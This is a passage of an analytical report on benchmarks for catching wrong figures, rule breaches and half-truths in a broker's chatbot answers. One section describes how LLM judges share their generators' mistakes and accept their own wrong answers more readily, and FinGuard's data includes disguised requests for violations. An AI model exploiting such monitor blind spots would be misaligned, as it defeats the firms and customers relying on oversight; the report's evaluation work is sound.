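Some versions also use the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* that firms using a model through a supplier's interface often cannot see its internal workings. Versions that compare only the texts avoid this problem but have to generate more answers.

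Without a source to check against, an LLM judge relies on what it learned in training. Kadotani and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo change one keyword in each of thousands of true sentences, for example by making a Scottish musician Irish, and then asked the same model whether the results contained misinformation. It detected 22% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned step by step. Those scores are long out of date. The model also detected more errors about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more readers, and that pattern probably still matters because very few people read about the fee of one bond fund. A firm would do better to put the fund's prospectus in the judge's prompt, which turns the judge into a grounding check.

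Guo and colleagues compared several of these methods on 1,200 answers that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had written about company filings. The table converts each method's cost per query into the cost of checking 100,000 answers.

| Method | What it needs | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers (SelfCheckGPT) | Five extra answers per question | 73% | $6,200 |
| Grounding check (HHEM) | Source documents | 76% | $100 |
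| General claim splitting (FActScore) | Source documents | 77% | Not reported |
| Financial claim splitting (FinGround) | Source documents and 3,200 training examples | 91% | $300 |
| FinGround with GPT-4o as the judge | Source documents | 95% | $4,700 |

The method that generates five extra answers cost the most and performed worst. The prices are out of date because GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but this method will still cost more than one that reads a single passage.

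The comparison favours FinGround because it was trained on financial examples, while the other systems were tested without adaptation. When HHEM and SelfCheckGPT were adapted to finance with smaller sets of examples, FinGround's lead shrank to about 10 and 12 points. Just over half of FinGround's false alarms involved hedged language, such as "approximately" or "may". Financial rules encourage firms to use cautious wording, so the system might flag some of a broker's most careful answers.

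### Checking a number against the right evidence

Aarnes and Setty (2026) ran the closest published test to the swapped-digit fee in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. They took real numerical claims, each paired with the evidence needed to check it, and altered the numbers in six ways. One was to replace a number with a random one of the same length, much as 0.36% might replace 0.63%.

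GPT-5.4 Pro, the newest model in the test, rejected 90% of the claims with a randomly replaced number, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 92%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rejected 99.5% after Aarnes and Setty trained it on altered claims, and a version less than a tenth of its size rejected 95%. A firm can use a small model instead of the largest one to catch wrong figures if it can train the small model on the right examples.

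Those examples have to include wrong figures. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B only on the original claims, the model accepted 96% of the true ones but rejected just 12.5% of those with a replaced number. It had apparently learned to accept any claim that resembled the evidence. A broker that trained a detector on its past answers could make the same mistake, and would not notice unless it tested the detector on copies of those answers with the figures changed.

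GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score on altered claims was only 74%, but that average includes two unusual alterations. In one, Aarnes and Setty replaced the number with # symbols and labelled the result false. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected only 17% of these claims, although a claim with a hidden number is arguably incomplete rather than false. In the other, they made the number negative, and the model rejected 39%. *NumPert* (2025), an earlier test with the same six alterations, also found models weakest on masked and negative numbers.

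False alarms are a bigger concern. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted only 78% of the unaltered true claims, compared with 93% for the trained Qwen3-8B. If 0.5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and these rates held, about 2% of GPT-5.4 Pro's flags and about 7% of Qwen3-8B's would be correct. The rates might be better for claims about a fund's fee, because a prospectus gives clearer evidence than is available for most political claims.

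Aarnes and Setty gave every model the right evidence, but a deployed checker has to find it. In FinGround's tests, the search step put the right passage among its top five results 84% of the time. At that rate, a checker that catches 90% of wrong fees when it has the passage, but approves any fee for which it finds no evidence, would catch only 76% of wrong fees overall. FinGround instead labels claims without evidence "unverifiable" and treats them as errors. This catches wrong fees when the search misses the evidence, but it also flags some correct ones.

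The evidence can also be out of date. If the fund raised its fee from 0.36% to 0.63% in April and the search still returns the March prospectus, the checker will approve the old fee and reject the new one. In a related problem, 31% of FinGround's false alarms came from restated figures, where the documents contain both an original number and its later correction.

In a conversation, the checker also has to know what the customer was asking about. "It charges 0.63%" is correct if "it" means the bond fund and wrong if the customer has switched to a different fund. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tests detectors on Korean financial dialogues because most financial benchmarks leave out errors of this kind. It distinguishes four types of error that occur when the documents contain the answer and a fifth that occurs when they do not and the chatbot invents one.

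### Which errors a detector misses

PHANTOM, a 2025 benchmark, contains questions about documents that companies and funds file with the SEC, including annual reports and the short prospectuses of mutual funds. Each question comes with a passage from a filing, a faithful answer and a false one. PHANTOM surrounds the passage with up to 30,000 tokens, or word fragments, of other text from filings to make the evidence harder to find.

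A high score on PHANTOM does not show which errors a detector can catch, so Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used PHANTOM's filings to test nine kinds of error separately. They had a model attempt 454 false answers of each kind, and a second check confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,086 attempts were false. An LLM judge then labelled them all.

| Kind of error | Share the judge missed |
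|---|---|
| False answer in PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| Drift from the instructions | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 23.6% |
| Wrong person, company or other entity | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong or invented regulatory requirement | 5.3% |

The judge caught more than nine in ten wrong numbers, so it would probably catch the 0.36% fee. These errors were small edits that left most of the correct answer intact. Within seven of the nine kinds of error, the judge was more likely to miss answers that differed more from the correct answer or the source. This is probably because a changed number contradicts a particular line in the filing, while a freer rewrite may add a conclusion that the filing neither states nor rules out, and the judge has to decide whether it follows.

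The judge missed 19% to 24% of false answers, whether it had a short or long passage from the filing. Its miss rate depended more on the question. It caught every false answer to 80 of the 454 questions and missed every false answer to four.

The judge's overall accuracy was 80%. Flagging every answer would have scored 89%, because 89% of the answers were false, but the published counts imply that the judge wrongly flagged only about 3% of the faithful answers.

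Chen and colleagues then rewrote the judge's instructions and raised its accuracy to 96%. They also gave the new version the correct answer to each question, which a firm checking its chatbot would not normally have. The results for the first judge are also inconsistent. In one table it catches every wrong date, and in another it misses 11% of them. The broad contrast between wrong numbers and faulty reasoning is more trustworthy than the exact miss rates.

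Length is a further weakness of PHANTOM's own false answers as test material. They average 77 words, compared with 35 for the faithful ones, so a detector could score well by flagging long answers without checking them against the filing.

### Looking for errors without a source

A compliance reviewer may also have to read a whole document and find its errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this task called FinED-Bench. It contains 973 Chinese financial documents, such as research reports, tender announcements and insurance contracts, with 4,123 planted errors at three levels. General errors, such as the date 30 February, require no expertise to spot. Financial knowledge errors include confusing debt with equity. Reasoning errors appear only when a reader compares parts of the document, for example when the text reports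 growth of 10.9% and the table below it shows 5.7%.

GPT-4o had an F1 of 52% on general errors, 47% on financial knowledge and 38% on reasoning. The strict scoring required a model to quote the faulty sentence and name the right one of 15 error types. GPT-4o found about two-thirds of the errors, but only 38% of its error reports were correct. Two second-year finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents had an F1 of 64%. They missed about half the errors but raised few false alarms.

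These scores are far below those in the number-checking tests because a model reading a whole document has to work out which of several thousand words to check, whereas a grounding check starts with a claim and a passage. This is harder in longer documents. The best F1 for any model was 60% on industry research reports but only 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents in the benchmark.

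The GPT scores on the main set are from May 2025 and are now out of date. He et al. also tested GPT-5 on an English set of 56 documents, where it found half the errors and had an F1 of 53%. That was the best result on that set, but newer models have since replaced GPT-5 too.

For FinED-Bench, five experts reviewed the planted errors and removed any that a reader could not infer from the document itself. A brochure with the swapped-digit fee would therefore qualify only if it contradicted itself, for example by also giving the annual cost of a $10,000 investment as $63. GPT-4o was poor at detecting such conflicts, with an F1 of 9% on calculation errors and 16% on inconsistent figures, compared with 81% on wrong units.

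General knowledge is not enough to check a claim that is new or obscure, so the checker also needs a source. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge about 20,000 Chinese news claims and rumours without any evidence. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, was right about 76% of the time on claims newer than its training data, and about ten percentage points more often when the test included claims that could have been in that data. The models are now outdated, but the firm has a similar problem because a fee that changed last month is also newer than the training data.

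The explanations were often worse than one would expect from the verdicts. Fabrication was the most common fault, accounting for about a third of the 4,891 flawed explanations. One model cited a nonexistent police report to confirm a false story about a butcher who had killed 12 people. Similarly, if a reviewer asks a judge to explain why a fee is correct, the judge could cite a prospectus it has never seen.

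News articles also provide evidence on texts that are mostly true. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven language models rewrote accurate articles to make them misleading, with finance as one of six subjects. A fact-checking agent, a language model that can search the web, then looked for support for each claim. It found support for about 96% of the claims in the original articles and for 25% to 83% in the rewrites, depending on how the researchers had prompted the models.

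At the top of that range, a reader who checks three claims at random has a 57% chance of finding support for all three. Comparing the rewrite with the original would expose the changes, but someone who finds the article online rarely has the original. A broker checking its own chatbot usually has the fund's documents to compare against.

Having the documents also saves money. The agent spent 18 cents checking each article, mostly on web searches. That was 12 times the average cost of generating an article, and 169 times the cost for the cheapest generator. Checking 100,000 texts of that length by web search would cost about $18,000, while FinGround's check against stored filings costs $300 for 100,000 answers. VEX-Bench's main score combines how readily a model produces misleading articles with how much checking they appear to need. VEX-Bench did not measure how often a detector catches them.

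### What counts as subtle

Test results conflict on whether detectors fail because errors are subtle, partly because researchers use "subtle" to mean different things.

Chen and colleagues found that false answers were easier to catch when they were closer to the correct answer. In FinGround's tests, figures that were numerically close to the truth were harder to catch. The system caught 90% of errors overall but only 71% of those within 5% of the correct value. Both results can be right, because a small edit can produce a large numerical error. Changing 0.63% to 0.36% alters two characters but lowers the fee by 43%. A fee of 0.61% would be close in both text and value, and more likely to go undetected.

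A firm can catch more near misses by comparing numbers with a strict tolerance. In FinGround's tests, this caught 89% of them but raised the false-alarm rate by about eight percentage points.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "subtle" to mean plausible. They tested seven LLM judges on pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one with a planted error. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers, and a separate run of GPT-4o rated how subtle each error was. Most judges exceeded 90% accuracy on most conditions in the full set. On the 39 pairs with planted factual errors in a harder set, accuracy ranged from 27% for GPT-4o-mini to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%.

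The judges' accuracy fell by up to 40 points when a Claude model wrote the errors instead of GPT-4o, even though the errors had the same subtlety rating. The rating therefore does not reflect everything that makes an error hard to catch, and a firm cannot assume that a judge which catches "subtle" errors from one generator will catch those from another. All seven judges are now outdated, but a newer judge would also be affected because the problem is in the test material.

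Plausibility matters most when the judge has no source. A judge could reject a bond fund fee of 36% from general knowledge, but a swapped-digit fee of 0.36% looks plausible. With the fee table, the judge can reject both by comparing numbers. The planted-error tests with good evidence suggest that current models catch about nine in ten such errors when they have the right document.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A model that changes Scotland to Ireland on request may well be able to name the right country, whereas a model that makes the mistake unprompted may not. Kadotani and colleagues tested how closely planted errors resemble real ones by masking the altered word and having the model fill the gap. The model filled in the planted falsehood only 3% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 0.8%, so most of the planted errors were not ones it would have made by itself.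 FinGround's test set avoids this problem because it consists of answers that models actually gave.

### When the judge shares the chatbot's mistakes

A firm might use the same model, or a closely related one, to write its answers and to check them. If the same misreading of a fee table occurs in both steps, the check will miss the error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure corrects for agreement by chance. In its simplest form it is:

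similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a chance agreement of 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions, more than five times the rate for independent models. The full measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give it.

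Without an answer key, nine judges then marked other models' answers to thousands of exam questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

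The models in that study are old, but newer ones may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a later analysis of more than 350 models that had a similar result. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were more strongly correlated.

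The overlap is greatest when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and without knowing which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 20% of another model's errors would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

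Choosing a different kind of model does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for grading text against a set of criteria. On 84 cases where one decision model was confident but wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, against an expected 50%. Human raters disagreed on many of these cases, so some of the apparent errors may reflect doubtful labels rather than a weakness shared by the models.

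These studies used exam questions, medical images and graded writing, and none tested a judge that had a fund's prospectus. The overlap may be smaller when the judge can look up the answer, because the judge then relies less on what it learned in training. The overlap could still be large when the document is confusing. For example, many funds have several share classes, which are versions of the same fund with different fees, and two similar models could both read the fee from the wrong row.

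The firm can avoid this for fees by keeping the current figure for each share class in a database and having an ordinary program compare it with the number in the chatbot's answer. The program shares no training data with the chatbot and costs almost nothing to run. It works only for facts that someone has entered in the database, and a model may still have to identify which fund and share class the customer means.

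## Benchmark tests on breaches of financial rules

A program can check a quoted fee against a database, but it cannot look up whether an answer is "fair and balanced". To flag breaches of a rule like that, a classifier needs the text of the rule, a large set of labelled examples, or both. Regulations supply the text but few examples, because they describe forbidden conduct in general terms.

### Building a classifier from regulations

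Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated the examples in *FinGuard* from regulations. They collected 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators and used a language model, Qwen3.5-397B, to extract the behaviour that each one prohibits. Software grouped similar behaviours, and three senior financial experts reworked the groups into 11 categories and 35 subcategories. One subcategory, "Misleading Marketing", covers false promotion and hidden risks. Others cover bribery, forged loan documents and insider trading.

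The model then wrote questions from imaginary users trying to break these rules. It produced about 14,000 direct questions and 42,000 disguised ones, in which the user might pose as a compliance officer or hide the request in technical language. It also rewrote every question as a compliant version on the same subject. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Without the compliant versions, a classifier could learn to flag any question that mentions fabricated statements.

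Dou and colleagues put the questions to a range of language models, including four versions without safety training, and collected about 1.46 million answers. Several Qwen models decided by majority vote whether each answer was safe or unsafe. The majority vote had an F1 score above 95% against human labels, but this was measured on only 50 examples.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 496,000 labelled questions and answers. In a final stage called self-play, the model wrote new questions with an intended label and tried to classify them. The reward for writing questions was highest when the model classified them correctly half the time, which steered it away from questions that were too easy or too hard.

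Dou and colleagues applied self-play only to the questions because they had no reliable source of labels for new answers. A broker would face the same problem with its chatbot's answers, which are subject to the rules on communications.

### Reading FinGuard's scores

The resulting test set, FinGuard-Bench, contains 1,020 question-answer pairs. FinGuard had an F1 of 85.43% on the answers. The best general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 (since replaced by newer models) and Qwen3.5-397B, both scored about 64%. The best general safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored 73% on its strict setting and 19% on its loose one. These two settings differ only in how they treat borderline content, so differences in that treatment may also explain some of the gap between systems.

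The published results give F1 without precision or sensitivity, so a firm cannot tell how many violations FinGuard missed. Of the 1,020 answers, 315 were violations, and the F1 is consistent with anything from 80 missed violations and no false alarms to no missed violations and 107 false alarms. If FinGuard missed 46 violations and raised 46 false alarms, its sensitivity would be 85% and its specificity 93.5%. At those rates, if 0.5% of a chatbot's answers were violations, about 6% of FinGuard's flags would be correct.

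A high F1 score is also easier to get when violations are common. In FinGuard-Bench, 72.9% of the questions are requests for a violation, so a program that flagged every question would score 84%. That is higher than any of the general models or safety classifiers scored, and marginally higher than FinGuard before self-play. The finished FinGuard scored 90% overall, but in the consumer-rights category, which includes misleading marketing, it scored 89%, below the 92% that a program would get by flagging every question.

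The result on answers is more impressive. Only 30.9% of them are violations, and flagging them all would score 47%.

Dou and colleagues also tested whether FinGuard could learn an institution's own policies. They took ten policy documents from sources outside the training data, used them to train the model further through self-play, and had experts write 100 questions that would break the policies. F1 rose from 68.42% to 93.62%. Because all 100 questions were violations, false alarms were impossible, and the scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 questions before the extra training and 88 after it. Policy documents alone evidently taught the model to flag more violations, but the test cannot show whether it also began to flag innocent questions.

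FinGuard also had an advantage on the main test, because the same process generated the training and test examples. Every model answered each question, and the data were then split by question–answer pair, so the training set could contain other answers to a test question.

Three experts labelled the test set by checking labels that the Qwen models had already assigned, which may have influenced them. They initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and dropped 30 pairs on which they still disagreed. The test set therefore omits some disputed answers of the kind a broker would still have to deal with, because customers would already have read them.

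### Helping someone to mislead

FinGuard-Bench mostly tests whether an assistant helps users commit financial violations, which is a different offence from the bond-fund chatbot's. Under its instructions, experts label an answer unsafe if it gives guidance, methods or encouragement for a violation. In one example, a user asks whether a back-end tool could get around the approval process for pulling clients' credit records, and the assistant replies that it could. In the misleading-marketing subcategory, the equivalent would be an assistant explaining how to hide a fund's risks when a salesperson asks.

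The bond-fund customer asks an honest question, and the answer itself breaks the rules. An expert who followed the instructions might well mark the answer that the fee is 0.36% as safe, because it doesn't tell anyone how to break a rule. The same is true of the answer that quotes only the fund's best years.

The cases in FinGuard-Bench closest to a chatbot deceiving a customer are the 2.9% of pairs, about 30, that join an innocent question to an unsafe answer. Some of these answers may volunteer a way around a rule rather than deceive the customer. These pairs have no separate score, and a classifier could miss all of them and still catch 90% of the violations. FinGuard could plausibly stop a chatbot from helping an employee write a deceptive brochure, but its score is very weak evidence that it would catch a chatbot deceiving a customer.

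### Real posts, and the text of the law

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify advertisements among 1,143 real English-language Instagram posts by influencers on a Dutch register. Under the Dutch advertising code, influencers must disclose when a post is an advertisement. The set contained 592 disclosed advertisements (with "#ad" and similar labels removed), 127 undisclosed advertisements and 424 ordinary posts.

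The best of three small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had an F1 of 93%, compared with 88% for a simple classifier based on word counts. The gap was much wider on 95 posts that had divided the experts or left them unsure. Gemini's F1 on these posts was about 80%, while the word-count classifier's fell by more than 30 points.

Gui and colleagues varied how much of the law they gave each model, from the titles of the codes to the full text with explanatory notes. The extra text did not consistently improve detection. With the full text and notes, GPT-5 nano's precision rose from 94% to 95%, but its sensitivity fell from 91% to 86%.

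The explanations did improve. The share of Gemini's explanations with no legal citation fell from 81% to 3%, and two legally trained assistants rated them more helpful. But a senior legal scholar who examined four of the models' explanations compared them to the work of a rather poor first-year law student. A compliance reviewer who sees a well-cited explanation could therefore trust a flag more than its accuracy justifies.

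The pattern suggests that the models recognise advertising from its style and make little use of the code. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether models use other rules. Five open models judged whether cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, including finance, complied with a stated rule. The study then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not", while keeping the case the same. Deleting the rule changed 5% of verdicts, replacing it 8%, and reversing it 7%.

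With the correct rule, the four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time, and without any rule their accuracy stayed within four points of that. The fifth model, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, normally works from a fixed list of harms. Given the rule as a custom category, it labeled almost everything compliant and was right 51% of the time.

These results partly reflect easy cases, in which the facts point to a violation whichever rule the prompt contains. Sadhu and colleagues also isolated the cases that a model judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases, and its verdicts on them followed the rule closely. The models are small or old by current standards, and the rule may have more effect on the verdicts of newer ones.

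LLM monitors can also depend on incidental clues in market surveillance. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) tested current models on detecting five kinds of market manipulation in simulated trading. Removing names that revealed actors' roles lowered the models' F1 scores by 8 to 18 percentage points. A detector trained for the task did better than the language models with the same evidence.

A broker would notice this weakness when a rule changes. A judge that has learned that projected returns are forbidden may keep flagging them after the firm adds the October 2026 exception to the judge's prompt. The firm can check for this by repeating Sadhu and colleagues' experiment on its own judge, with cases whose correct verdict depends on the new wording.

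### When most items are violations

Auditing financial reports seems well suited to automation, because accounting standards list what a company must disclose. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes work on this task with the accounting firm PwC Germany. A model received a requirement and the relevant passages from a company's report, and decided whether the passages met the requirement. The models were Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

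The largest Llama-2 model had the best F1 for detecting noncompliance with international accounting standards, at 87.5%, with a sensitivity of 96% and a precision of 80%. But 82 of the 100 test items were noncompliant, so a program that labelled every item noncompliant would have had a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 82%. Berger and colleagues were not confident in off-the-shelf models for this work.

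The table compares the best F1 in each test with the score from flagging everything.

| Test material | Share to detect | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGuard-Bench questions | 73% | 84% | 90% |
| FinGuard-Bench answers | 31% | 47% | 85% |
| Influencers' posts | 63% | 77% | 93% |
| Passages from financial reports | 82% | 90% | 87.5% |

The FinGuard-Bench answers have the lowest share of violations in the table, and even that share is 62 times the 0.5% assumed for the chatbot. The ranking by best F1 is also misleading, because FinGuard's 85% on answers is the lowest score in the last column but the furthest above what a program could get by flagging everything.

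### Experts and checklists as the answer key

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how sure the expert was. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a five-point scale instead. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for imaginary AI systems, such as one for credit scoring. Six people with legal training, three per excerpt, then scored how likely each system was to comply with a particular article of the EU AI Act.

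The annotators' agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one habitually harsh and the other lenient. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

The answer key was the median of the three experts' scores, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of it on 113 of the 120 excerpts. On the credit-scoring excerpt the median is 5, although one expert thought compliance very unlikely. If that expert had noticed a fault that the other two missed, a model that also missed it would receive full marks. Subtle faults are the most likely to cause such a split.

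Some models were also consistently lenient. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a higher compliance score than the experts' median on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on 2%. An average error would hide this leniency, which matters a great deal to a firm because a lenient judge approves misleading text. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its scores agreed less well with the experts' on every other measure. All these models are now out of date.

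Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, replaced the overall verdict with a checklist. Their 4,435 questions contain hidden legal problems, such as a request to use people's previous salaries in an insurance pricing system. The questions come from Chinese and EU laws on AI, data and online services, and do not cover the conduct rules for selling investments. Each has a list of points that a good answer must include and another of points it must not include:

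score = 0.6 × share of required points included + 0.4 × share of forbidden points avoided

An answer that only refuses scores 40% because it avoids every forbidden point. Ten of the 24 models scored less than that. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5%, ahead of the 73% average of three legal experts who answered a 2% sample of the questions. The experts avoided all the forbidden points but mentioned only 55% of the required ones. They had to give only a brief explanation, so they may have spotted the problem but written less about it. The published score for GPT-5.5 is 79%, but calculating the score from its figures for required and forbidden points gives 91%.

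Zhang and colleagues compared an LLM judge's marks with one human evaluator's on 36 answers, all written by a legal expert, and found a weighted kappa of 0.79. The judge then marked more than 100,000 answers written by language models. These may be longer or more fluent than the expert's answers, or wrong in different ways. The comparison is too small and too unlike the real task to establish the judge's error rate.

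A checklist could still help a broker, because a specific rule such as "the answer about past returns must mention the worst year" is easier to check than "the answer must be balanced". However, someone has to write a list for each kind of question, and the list will miss any fault that nobody thought to include.

### The missing test on FINRA and FCA standards

No public benchmark appears to measure how well classifiers detect text that breaches FINRA's or the FCA's standards for communications. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, come closest. Their method extracts the obligations from any rulebook and generates four test questions for each, from a direct request to one that presses the model to break the rule. An LLM judge then decides whether the model's answers comply. They applied the method to 11 documents, including a 2026 FINRA document, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest and parts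 of MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services.

These three sources yielded 181 obligations. A panel of language models classified only 25.4% of them (about 46) as rules that an AI assistant could obey or break in a single reply or action. Many financial rules instead bind the firm, for example by requiring it to keep records or supervise staff. A classifier that reads one message at a time cannot detect a breach of those rules.

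Rhodes and Singer measure whether a model obeys the rules, not whether a classifier detects violations, but their results are still useful to anyone planning to use an LLM judge. Across all the documents, the ranking of the models stayed the same under three judges, but one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A broker could therefore use such a judge to choose between two chatbots, but could not safely rely on its score to tell FINRA that its chatbot complies 88% of the time.

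FINRA's letters about the communications that brokers file may provide material for a better benchmark, with the regulator's own judgments as labels. Someone would first have to separate misleading text from technical breaches. The benchmark would also contain few chatbot conversations, because brokers rarely have to file correspondence.

### From a benchmark to a working system

Even a benchmark with perfect labels would leave out much of what determines whether a firm catches misleading answers from its AI system. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue that a financial firm should not approve an AI system on benchmark scores alone. They work for Prometeia, a consultancy that has validated such systems for financial institutions. Their article is a position paper and reports no experiment.

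A deployed system has many parts besides the model. It searches documents, assembles a prompt, calls other software and determines when to pass a case to a person. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the model is good. A public benchmark also doesn't cover the firm's own products, customers and internal policies. And when a supplier replaces the model, the old test results may no longer hold, even if the new model has a higher benchmark score.

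Payzun and colleagues call benchmarks "sampling instruments", and none of the broker's conversations could have entered the sample in FinGuard-Bench. The paper recommends building tests from the firm's own documents and likely situations, and reporting the worst failures alongside the averages. The firm would repeat the tests after each change to the model, prompt or documents, and would have experts check any LLM judge.

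Benchmark authors can accept most of this. Marino and colleagues describe their test as a starting point and say that a good score does not show that a model is ready for legal practice. FinGuard's training process can use an institution's own policies, and Rhodes and Singer's method accepts any rulebook, so neither is limited to the rules it was tested on. Payzun and colleagues agree that benchmarks are useful for comparing models and for initial screening.

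The best argument for benchmarks is that they save work. At a violation rate of 0.5%, a firm would have to read about 63,000 random answers to find as many violations as FinGuard-Bench contains. A firm can therefore use a benchmark to rule out weak classifiers with little effort. Three of the four safety classifiers that Dou and colleagues tested scored lower on answers than a program that flags everything, so a broker could reject them without labelling any conversations.

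A high score is only a reason to test the classifier on the broker's own chatbot. The broker could take real customer questions, have a registered principal label the chatbot's replies under Rule 2210, and add altered replies so that the test contains enough violations. It should keep the replies on which reviewers disagree, and report separately how many misstated fees, omitted risks and unsuitable recommendations the classifier catches. The test would be small and specific to one firm, but it would include honest questions with misleading answers, which make up only 2.9% of FinGuard-Bench.

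## Benchmark tests on omission, imbalance and the reader's situation

Suppose the bond fund averaged 2% a year over the six years other than its best three and its worst one. Its average over all ten years is then 2.1%, but a customer who is told only about the returns of 8%, 7% and 6% may expect about 7% a year. Checking each claim, however carefully, would not catch the problem, because all three figures are correct and the answer misleads by omitting the other seven years.

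HiSS is a fact-checking method in which a language model splits a claim into parts and verifies each one. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) reports that HiSS recognised only 38% of political half-truths, which the paper defines as claims that are accurate but lack important context.

### From a true statement to a false impression

To catch a half-truth, a detector has to determine what a fair account would contain, what the text leaves out, and whether the omission changes what the reader believes. TRACER, a program built by Tang and colleagues, starts with evidence about the claim and separates the facts the claim includes from those it omits. In the best-years answer, the omitted facts would include the 12% loss and the other six years, but also irrelevant details such as the address of the fund manager's office.

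TRACER then states the conclusion that the claim suggests, in this case that the fund usually returns 6% to 8%. It lists the assumptions behind that conclusion, such as that the three years were typical, and checks whether the conclusion would still hold if each were false. If the conclusion depends on an assumption, TRACER searches the omitted facts for evidence for or against it. The 12% loss contradicts the assumption that the three years were typical, so TRACER should change its verdict from true to half-true. The office address affects no assumption, so it doesn't change the verdict.

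This filter is needed because every text leaves out almost everything that could be said. Without it, TRACER had an F1 of 61% on half-truths, but false alarms lowered its average F1 across true, half-true and false claims to 62%. With the filter, the average was 66% and the half-truth score barely changed.

Adding TRACER to HiSS raised the share of half-truths detected from 38% to 67%, and precision from 54% to 55%. HiSS alone had accepted a claim that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy" because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found that electricity rates had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

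A broker could not expect the same results. The test used claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already investigated, and TRACER's evidence came from PolitiFact's articles, so a journalist had found the missing facts before the program started. Only 93 of the 2,000 test claims were true, whereas most of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of those 93, its real false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Tang and colleagues say they have not tested TRACER on finance or health.

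The labels also fit the best-years answer poorly. The benchmark counts PolitiFact's "Mostly True" and "Half True" ratings as half-truths and its "Mostly False" rating as false. But when PolitiFact adopted the Mostly False rating, Selby (2011) explained in *Introducing, Mostly False* that such a claim contains some truth but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression". The benchmark's score on half-truths therefore leaves out some of the worst omissions. The best-years answer fits the Mostly False description well, so the benchmark might count it as an ordinary falsehood.

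### When the detector must find the missing facts

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, made the task more realistic by having their system, RADAR, search about 42,000 documents for evidence. One copy of a language model plays a politician who builds the best case for the claim. Another plays a scientist who looks for weak or missing context in the same 20 passages, and a third judges the debate.

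With GPT-4o mini, an older model, RADAR's F1 on half-truths was 61% when it received all the evidence and 57% when it had to search for evidence. A version that searched without the debate scored 42%, so having one model argue against a claim seems to help when the evidence is incomplete. With complete evidence, RADAR did no better on half-truths than HiSS with TRACER.

RADAR's F1 was only 24% in the cherry-picking category of AVeriTeC, a set of claims checked against the open web. That category also includes claims on which the evidence conflicts, so the score doesn't measure detection of omissions alone. Still, the low score suggests that RADAR's results on PolitiFact claims may not carry over to other material.

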